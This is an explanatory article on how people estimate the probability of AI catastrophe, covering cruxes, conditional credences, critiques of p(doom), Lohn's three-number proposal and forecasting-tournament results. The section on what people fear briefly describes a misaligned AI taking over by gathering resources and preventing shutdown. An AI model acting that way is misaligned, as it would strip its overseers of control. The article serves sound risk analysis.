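# Finding the cruxes in disagreements about advanced AI risk, and the reasoning behind a headline probability

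## Credences, cruxes and the probability of an AI catastrophe

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. A Boston programmer apparently coined the term in 2009, according to *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, an article in the Canadian newspaper L'Express that relies on the New York Times for this account. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, recalls that the New York Times was calling it a "morbid new statistic" by 2023. The term spread widely in the general press in September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said publicly that AI could kill everyone.

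People's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe run from zero to 99.99%. Loose wording accounts for part of that spread, since one person means extinction within ten years and another means any permanent loss of human control, at any date. The rest comes from differences in other beliefs, such as how soon very powerful AI will arrive or whether anyone will be able to control it. Forecasters, philosophers and AI researchers have developed methods for finding those beliefs and working out which would change a person's estimate if they turned out to be wrong.

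Small differences in the probability of extinction can matter a good deal because extinction would kill everyone. In the blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could lower this probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, about a thousandth of everyone alive.

### What people fear

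*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), a guide for readers of the news site Axios, reports that experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: people using extremely powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it.

Misuse is the easier path to picture, because somebody wants to do harm and AI supplies skill that they lack. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety (Grey and Segerie, 2025), gives the example of one motivated person using AI to do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money, such as designing a new pathogen. The AI system may work exactly as its makers designed it.

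In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) describe two ways people could lose control to a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals that differ from what people intended. People might hand decisions over to it, because a firm or an army that waits for human judgement loses to a faster rival that doesn't. Or the system might take over, because almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach with more resources and without anyone switching the machine off. Growiec and Prettner stress that the machine need not be conscious or hostile, as long as its objectives conflict with ours over something like energy or computing power.

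Grey and Segerie add a slower danger in which no single system misbehaves. People depend on AI for more and more, power becomes concentrated in a few hands, and humanity gradually loses control of its future. Only some people count this when they give a p(doom).

They also separate two levels of severity. A catastrophic risk affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. An existential risk leaves no such room, so an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If an engineered pandemic killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt, that would be catastrophic but not existential. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might count as existential even if it killed far fewer people. Growiec and Prettner say that p(doom) typically refers to extinction within the 21st century, but Scribner notes that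 some people include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. "Headline probability" is the more neutral term for the single figure someone gives, whatever they mean by doom.

### Credences and cruxes

A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, stated as a probability between 0 and 1 (or as a percentage). Suppose railway workers have threatened to strike. Maria thinks they probably will, and her credence that they will is 0.6. She hasn't calculated this number from anything, and her brother Tom can have a different credence without either of them having made a logical mistake.

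A conditional credence is the probability a person gives to one claim on the assumption that another is true. Maria thinks that if they go by train and the strike is on, they have an even chance of missing the ceremony, so her conditional credence in missing it, given a strike, is 0.5. She could keep that figure even if she became almost certain that the strike would not happen.

The main question is whether to drive or take the train. Maria wants to drive because of the strike and the view from the coast road. If the union called off the strike, she would take the train despite the view. The strike is therefore her crux, meaning a claim or question whose answer would substantially change a person's view on the main question. The view isn't a crux, even though it is a sincere reason that she might argue for at length.

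Tom wants to take the train. He gives the strike a credence of only 0.1, but he would drive if he learned it was going ahead. So the strike is a crux for him too, and because they disagree about it, it is a double crux. They can stop arguing about cars and trains and ring the railway company to ask about the strike.

Disagreements about AI are seldom easy to settle, but people do have cruxes about it. Gowers describes what looks like one of his. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. Gowers's main argument then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all, and he doubted that it had them. Someone who is unworried because of that doubt should become more worried on learning that AI systems do have wants, or that the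 danger doesn't depend on wants in the ordinary sense. Growiec and Prettner hold something close to the second view. Gowers now describes his earlier arguments as the kind that occur to people when they first think about the matter, and to which others worked out replies long ago. He says he is still far too uncertain to argue for a position.

### What people have said

Anyone who wants to compare two headline probabilities needs to know the event and the deadline behind each. Both get lost very easily.

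The figure that set off the alarm of September 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reproduces the post. The estimate is for the death of every human being by about September 2036. Shendruk quotes the same sentence but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also gives the earlier date, and L’Express credits the 10% to a different person, Jacob Coxon. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) he said that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. These reports probably mix up the two statements. The error matters because,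 if the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would amount to only about 4% by the end of 2030.

In the same week, a BBC interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about that forecast and whether he, too, put the risk of AI wiping out humanity, perhaps in the next ten years, at more than 10%. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. He has also given a widely quoted figure of 10% to 20%. In the interview that Fortune quotes, that figure is for AI systems taking over, with no date attached, and he called it a "wild guess". Takeover is different from extinction, so the two figures neither confirm nor contradict each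 other.

Some higher figures specify a clear event and deadline. According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a summit on 23 October 2026 that the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years was one in three. The best-known figures near certainty are harder to use because the sources reporting them give no deadline. Scribner reports a figure of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and Shendruk lists Yudkowsky at above 95%.

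Superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, are at the low end of the range. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, asked 169 experts and forecasters about threats to humanity. The Irish Times reports that the superforecasters' estimates for the end of the century were 0.38% for extinction caused by AI and 2.1% for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population. Changing only the event, from extinction to catastrophe, makes the estimate more than five times as high.

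Changing the deadline can change the probability as much. Harford reports on a project that uses AI systems to forecast the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people. The forecasts were under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, put the probability of doom by 2050 even lower, at "literally zero", in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate that Shapira published after the summer of 2026. He reasons that AI is a game with many players, in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single system can take control of the future. He also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been replaced by a silicon one. Many people would call that outcome doom, so comparing his zero with someone else's 10% requires knowing whether each of them counts it.

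Some people will not put a number on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune in August 2026 that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "not zero" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). She declined to be more specific and called such estimates "just guessing" (Basir, 2026, *Can AI cause human extinction?*). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) reject the use of these figures in policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. A person without a number can still have cruxes, so one can ask Ibrahim what she would need to learn to become much more or much less worried.

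### How one number can hide two opposite views

Nearly all the arithmetic in this field rests on a single rule. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose that, in the wedding example, Maria gives in and they take the train. Her credence that the strike goes ahead is 0.6, and her credence that they miss the ceremony if it does is 0.5. Her credence that both happen is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In a hundred imagined Saturdays like this one, sixty have a strike, and on thirty of those they arrive too late. Her credence in missing the ceremony for any reason should be a little higher than 0.3, since they might also oversleep.

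For AI, let A be the arrival of powerful AI this century and B a catastrophe that it causes. Growiec and Prettner write the probability of B given A as p(doom|TAI), where the vertical bar means "given" and TAI is transformative AI, their term for machines that do every economically valuable task better than people can. If such a catastrophe can only happen once powerful AI exists, the headline probability is the credence in A multiplied by the credence in B given A.

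Two hypothetical people, Ann and Ben, both report a headline probability of 20% for an AI catastrophe this century. Ann gives an 80% chance that powerful AI arrives this century, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it does. Ben puts these probabilities at 25% and 80%.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives this century | 80% | 25% |
| Catastrophe, if it arrives | 25% | 80% |
| Headline probability | 20% | 20% |
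| Headline, on learning that powerful AI is certain to arrive | 25% | 80% |
| Headline, on learning that it will not arrive | 0% | 0% |
| Headline, on learning that catastrophe is certain if it arrives | 80% | 25% |

A survey that recorded only the headline probability would show Ann and Ben agreeing, though they disagree about both of the claims behind it. If they both learned that powerful AI was certain, Ann, who already expected it, would move from 20% to 25%. Ben would move from 20% to 80%, leaving them 55 percentage points apart.

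The crux that could alarm Ben is whether powerful AI is coming, while Ann's is whether it would be dangerous. If they learned that powerful AI would certainly cause a catastrophe if built, Ann's probability of catastrophe would rise to 80%. Ben's would rise only to 25%, because he already thought it very dangerous but doubted that anyone would build it. This assumes that news about the danger doesn't change anyone's mind about whether powerful AI will arrive. In practice it might, since a government that knew a machine was sure to kill everyone would presumably try to ban it. Either of them would drop to zero on learning that powerful AI was not coming, but Ann thinks that unlikely and Ben more or less expects it.

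A person's current probability should also equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who expects on balance to become more worried should already be more worried. In the table, Ben thinks there is a 25% chance he will end up at 80% and a 75% chance he will end up at zero, which averages to his current 20%. Ann's figures average out in the same way.

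### From a headline probability to a decision

The first step is to be clear about what a single probability can and cannot convey. The next is elicitation, the procedure for asking for a credence and recording it, which requires the details missing from the newspaper reports. Harford credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with the remedy for vague forecasts, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait.

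The next step is decomposition, which means calculating the headline probability from credences in separate claims. Ann and Ben needed two claims, but real cases usually need more. Once two people have laid out their claims side by side, they can look for a crux, and with luck a double crux. They will then want to operationalise it by restating it as a question with a date and written criteria for settling it. The date matters more here than in most forecasting because, as Harford remarks, waiting for the deadline is not a satisfactory plan when the prediction is the death of all humans. A useful crux must therefore be settled well before then.

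Only some questions of this kind are worth investigating, and researchers can measure how far an answer would shift one person's forecast or bring two people's forecasts closer together. Sceptics and worried experts have tried to do this together. Other researchers have mapped the positions of many people at once, because a crux for one pair may not matter to another. Funders with limited budgets then have to choose which open questions to pay someone to answer.

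## What a single probability hides and what it is good for

Even Yudkowsky thinks people should stop exchanging probabilities of doom. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread on X in which he complains that the number now works as "some sort of weird astrological sign". Some people who worry far less about AI dislike the figure too. Its defenders mostly make modest claims, such as that it gets a conversation going. The complaints differ a good deal, so a reply that answers one may not answer the others.

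### The event, the date and what people do about it

A bare "20%" doesn't specify an event or a date. Someone asking for a probability in a conversation or questionnaire can define both, for example by asking for the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100. But this doesn't clarify a figure that someone gave an interviewer years ago, and the definition can be lost when somebody repeats the answer, as happened to Hubinger's ten-year forecast.

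A precise definition can also miss what people care about. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, discuss a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. To make the question answerable, its writers defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure but thought it of little use to a government, since exam results don't even show whether AI can replace a worker. Extinction is easier to define than intelligence, but loss of human control isn't, and anyone who writes criteria for it will face the same difficulty.

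Even a clear event and date leave out what people do in the meantime. Yudkowsky's first objection is that the useful probability is conditional on some action. Suppose Carla gives a 55% chance of catastrophe if AI companies carry on as they are, and 5% if governments impose strict limits. She is 90% sure that the limits will come. Her headline probability is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%

Carla and David both report a 10% risk, but David gives 10% with or without limits, while Carla thinks the limits matter enormously. If a minister heard Carla's figure and decided the risk was too small to justify limits, that decision would, by her estimate, raise the risk to 55%.

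A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why this problem is worse for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, then estimate how much a deflection mission would lower it. AI has no such starting point, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so that their products work. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* suggests asking separately for the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) soon and with present techniques. A commenter objected that developers will be using different techniques by then, so the answer might be far too high and people would still quote it as a forecast. Asking for a probability under each of two or three policies, as in Carla's case, avoids most of this trouble but gives several probabilities instead of one.

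### What would change the number

Ann and Ben's matching 20% gave no hint of which piece of news would alarm either of them.

The essay *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that the figure is still a fast way to find out what to talk about. Its example is asking someone who develops AI at a leading company. An answer below 1% suggests that the person hasn't met the arguments for worrying, so the conversation should start there. Someone who answers 80% already accepts those arguments, so the conversation can move on to what a person in that job ought to do. In either case, the next question is "why?". But the essay also says that the number isn't very useful between two people who know the basics, and that they would do better to discuss how the world might survive.

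This works when the answers are far apart, because 1% and 80% can't come from the same beliefs. When the answers match, they don't show whether the beliefs behind them differ. Ann and Ben would each hear "20%" and move on. A low number also isn't good evidence that someone doesn't know the arguments. The superforecasters' estimates were very low, even though they had spent months in a tournament where the participants tried to persuade one another.

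Yudkowsky would rather ask for the least people would have to do to prevent extinction. The answer can show how someone thinks the danger works. A person who says "a worldwide ban" sees the danger differently from one who says "competent testing at three companies". But the question is hard to answer, and commenters asked whose policy he meant and how low the risk must be for extinction to count as prevented.

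Another remedy is to keep the number and ask how a given event would change it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, describes two hypothetical people who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and 10%. They consider an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off electricity across the United States for a day. The first person gives the attack a 1% chance and would raise the probability of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The second already expects the attack, giving it an 80% chance, and would raise the probability of catastrophe only to 10.2%.

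The example also contains a mistake. By the multiplication rule, the first person's credence in an attack followed by a catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is ten times the one in a million that this person gave for a catastrophe by any route, so at least one of the three figures has to change. Had the person said "practically impossible", "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried", nobody could have caught the error. This is an advantage of numbers over words, but it takes several numbers, because a single headline probability has no other figure to be checked against.

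### Whether such figures can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection, which would stand even if everyone defined the event and listed the evidence that would change their minds. Governments owe a justification to those burdened by AI restrictions, such as companies that benefit from models anyone can download, and "an expert said 10%" isn't one. They argue that none of the usual ways to justify a probability to a sceptic works for extinction by AI.

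An insurer can estimate a driver's accident risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can accept. For extinction by AI, people have suggested reference classes such as the extinction of animals and the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither is informative about the main uncertainties, which are whether somebody will build a superintelligent machine and whether they will lose control of it.

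Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has destroyed civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. There is no comparable model for AI risk, because the unknowns concern technical progress and how governments behave.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which produces what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They acknowledge that a good track record can justify trusting someone's judgement about elections or wars. Their most original argument is that no track record could show skill at judging very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, and so reports 1% even when the true chance is one in a million, which is ten thousand times too high.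 Under the logarithmic score, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that the first had the better score. Under the Brier score, the other standard method used here, each would need around a trillion. The numbers are this large because few questions have true probabilities below 1%, and the exaggeration worsens the score on each so little that luck has a much larger effect.

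These totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike, and a rough calculation suggests that about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. The argument still holds, because that many questions would take 27 years at ten a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to join the field and because a high number can signal loyalty to a cause. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to aim high. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out the reasons forecasters might aim too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify the estimate. This argument is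 about the burden of proof, and it can't show that the risk is small. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could be so sure when nobody can estimate the risk, and the Metaculus product manager asked how large the increase would be.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a related complaint, that events can't show that a p(doom) was wrong. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 in every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, and anyone could check his calculation. But if humanity survives, someone who gave AI a 30% chance of destroying it can point to the 70% chance they gave survival. A single forecast of rain is just as hard to prove wrong, but a weather forecaster earns trust by making thousands of forecasts. The main difficulty with a p(doom)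 is therefore, again, that it has no such track record behind it.

The Metaculus product manager cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a case where numerical forecasts helped despite having no obvious reference class. While commentators contradicted one another, the site's combined forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. The example is a good argument for forecasting wars but a weaker one for forecasting AI risk, because events settled the Ukraine question within three months and forecasters can practise on other wars and crises.

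Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that published probabilities can be useful even if they are inaccurate. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that debates about AI policy assume the risk is big enough to matter, though hardly anyone says how big they think it is. Once the estimates of experts and forecasters are public, a newcomer can say "I'm much less worried than these people" and explain what they missed. He compares this with the surveys that have asked economic forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. AI risk estimates can track opinion as those surveys do, but their accuracy is harder to check, because new inflation figures regularly show which forecasts were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor add that published estimates can pull later ones towards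 them, so forecasters might converge without having learned anything. Karger also says that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities properly, and that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" without an explanation.

Using words instead of a number doesn't help much. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that it is "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, though the second would require overturning known physics. Percentages would distinguish the two. But people can agree on what a percentage means and still disagree sharply about whether it is alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan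 and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

The strongest reply is that weighing costs against benefits requires some number. Somebody has to judge whether a safety measure lowers the chance of catastrophe enough to justify its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify stopping AI development, so drastic policies would end up resting on an unsupported figure. Cosmos Institute adds that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches, start with cheap, reversible steps, and ask for results before spending more.

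That is sensible advice, but it still relies on probabilities. A government that takes precautions against AI and none against alien invasion has compared two risks, however roughly. But it often doesn't need a precise number. Suppose a measure is worthwhile whenever the risk of extinction exceeds 0.1%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38% and the AI experts gave 3%, so both groups should approve of the measure without settling who is right. If it were worthwhile only above 1%, they would split and would have to argue about the number. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their reader reasonably added that the measures should also do good if the risk is high.

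### Evidence and ignorance in the same figure

A probability of 50% can come from thorough knowledge or from none. Alexander gives three examples in which your probability of heads should be 50%: a fair coin, a coin you suspect is biased without knowing which way, and an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you how. He sees nothing wrong with this. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and you can ask separately how much someone knows. Similarly, people don't consider English flawed because a philosopher who has spent a lifetime on the existence of God and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds may both say "I'm not sure".

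Alexander is right about what a probability means, but the person hearing it often needs the other answer as well, because it affects how far the number could move. Suppose you know that a coin lands heads either nine times in ten or one time in ten, and you think the two equally likely. Your probability of heads is 50%, as it would be for a fair coin. You toss it once and it lands heads. Now you are 90% sure that it's the kind that favours heads, and your probability of heads on the next toss is

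0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

One toss of a coin you knew was fair would have left you at 50%. Someone could tell the two cases apart by asking how a toss would change your estimate, but a headline figure in a newspaper comes without that answer.

### Lohn's three numbers

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes recording ignorance alongside the evidence. He draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for reasoning from incomplete evidence.

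Lohn begins with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three could show anything. Lohn uses "Belief" as a technical term for the strength of the evidence in favour of an outcome, which differs from a credence. You know of only one star among the six faces, so the Belief in a star on the next roll is 1/6. The Plausibility of a star is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against it. You can rule out only the two blank faces, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If someone asked you for a probability, you might go by the faces you have seen and say 1/3.

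The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from not knowing what is on some of the die's faces. If you read those faces, both figures would equal the ordinary probability. Lohn argues that probability works best when the uncertainty is about the roll, but that with AI most of the uncertainty is about what is on the faces.

He would therefore have each expert give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there will not (N), and ignorance (I). He writes them as [C, N, I], which for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other quantities follow:

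Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

The formula for probability omits ignorance and depends only on how the available evidence divides. Two people can therefore give the same probability from very different states of mind, or share the same Belief and give very different probabilities.

| Lohn's example | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
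| Expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% |
| Possible sceptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Possible worried group | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 25% |

Two experts could both put the probability of a catastrophe at 25%. One claims to know everything relevant and finds a catastrophe fairly implausible, while the other has almost no evidence either way and can't rule one out. A minister advised by the second expert might fund research first, but the first expert has in effect said there is nothing left to find out.

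The last two rows use probabilities from a Forecasting Research Institute study, in which a worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold gap. Lohn invented the triplets to show that the two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe. They would then agree about the evidence for it but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. He doesn't think they actually believe this. He infers from the reasons they gave that the worried group would have a high C and the sceptics a high N. But nobody asked the groups for their triplets, which can't be worked out from the two probabilities alone.

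### Combining two experts

Lohn next considers two imaginary experts, one 15% confident of a catastrophe and the other 20%, and works out what their estimates imply together. The answer depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent.

Suppose each expert is certain of having all the relevant knowledge, so that the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Treating the two assessments as independent, Lohn multiplies them:

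Both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

Both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

In conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, or 0.71, so that it sums to one, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

Experts who said 15% and 20% have a combined estimate of 4.2%, lower than either, because each supplies separate evidence against a catastrophe, and two such pieces of evidence are stronger than one. If both experts had read the same articles, combining their estimates this way would count the articles twice. For that case Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a method closer to averaging.

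If the remainder is instead pure ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, so there is no conflict and the two rules give the same result. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.32 and Plausibility is 1.

Lohn also tries an intermediate approach. An analyst takes the experts who claimed complete knowledge, trusts each only 30%, and treats the other 70% as ignorance. This gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], where the last number in each set is the share assigned to ignorance.

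| What the experts' remainder represents | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts trusted 30% | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts trusted 30% | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

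### How well the proposal holds up

The same 15% and 20% can yield a Belief of 0.03 or 0.32, depending mostly on what the analyst assumes about the remainder. Nobody can therefore confidently convert experts' published probabilities into triplets without asking the experts new questions.

The choice of rule matters most when the experts claim complete knowledge. Dempster's rule then makes a catastrophe 4.2% plausible, and Yager's makes it 32% plausible. Lohn's formula converts both results to a probability of 4.2%, so the rules disagree only about how much ignorance there is, which is what the method is supposed to record. Lohn suggests that Yager's rule may suit cases where experts conflict because each is partly ignorant, but both experts in this example claim complete knowledge.

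A worse problem is that the conversion formula ignores how much is unknown. Lohn considers an expert who says "25%" but means that there is some evidence for a catastrophe, none against it and a great deal still unknown, which gives the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75]. The formula makes the probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0), or 1, so an expert who admits to knowing only a quarter of what matters would have to be certain of catastrophe. The triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] also gives a probability of 1. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], the formula divides zero by zero.

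The formula also conflicts with one of Lohn's own examples. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Lohn says the probability of Mustard's guilt must be above 80%, because an unreliable witness may still be right, but that there is no basis for saying how far above. The triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2], which the formula converts to a 100% probability of guilt.

One could instead split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The expert with [0.25, 0, 0.75] would then have a probability of 62.5%, which isn't absurd. But [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would come to 49.9%, while [0.25, 0.75, 0] would stay at 25%, so the two would no longer match. Lohn's demonstration that both mean 25% therefore depends on a formula that gives absurd results in other cases. His broader point, that one probability can stand for very different amounts of knowledge, doesn't depend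 on the formula, since Alexander's coin example also shows it.

It is unclear where the three numbers would come from. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the information needed for the assessment they have. You can say that you have seen half the faces of a die because you know it has six, but nobody knows how much information a forecast about AI would need. An expert who can't justify 25% to Narayanan and Kapoor is unlikely to find it easier to justify 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The triplet also needs a defined event and a date, just as the single probability did.

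Lohn concedes much of this. He calls the variety of combination rules, and the strange results they can produce, an important shortcoming. He says that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that they may be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. They might be more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. Nobody can test which is more accurate without a run of catastrophes, and he says that accuracy isn't his main aim. He wants people to think and talk about the risk more clearly, and he accepts that probability may turn out to be the best tool for that.

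He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts can answer the two added questions in plain words, by naming specific evidence that others can dispute.

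## Asking for probabilities that can be compared

Before a public event at Harvard University, researchers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was around 50%. When the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers almost the same question in 2023, the median was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests several reasons for the gap. The audience had chosen to attend, the question now included the word "unimpeded", people picked from ranges such as 40–60% instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys. Because these differences all occurred together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

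Anyone asking for a probability has to specify the event, the deadline, and the assumptions respondents should make. They also have to choose whom to ask, what form the answer should take, and whether respondents should take other people's views into account. Two surveys that differ on any of these can produce very different figures even when their respondents have the same beliefs.

### The tournament of 2022

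The Forecasting Research Institute avoided many of these problems in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament by asking different groups identical questions. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. Only 29 AI experts forecast the risk of extinction by AI in 2100, so their median comes from a small sample.

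Everyone received background material, including any earlier expert estimates. They then went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and wrote out their reasons for others to criticise. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can be paid for the accuracy of a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses this method. It gives people a reason to understand their opponents, but if everyone is wrong in the same way, it rewards them for predicting the shared error.

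The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce agreement, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recalls. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The tournament report gives these medians for extinction caused by AI, along with those from a separate survey of the public:

| Median probability of extinction caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
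|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

Individual answers varied enormously within each group. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered for 2100, the highest figure was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the AI experts gave figures between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones. For 2030, the AI experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The two groups' medians for 2100 differ only by a factor of eight, so knowing someone's group gives little idea of their own figure.

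The forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The event

The superforecasters who look relaxed about AI in that table still think a smaller AI disaster is likely. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median expert said 62%. A newspaper could accurately report either that superforecasters expect an AI disaster or that they think AI doom very unlikely. The two views are compatible because a cyberattack that killed nobody would count as a disaster here if it did enough financial damage.

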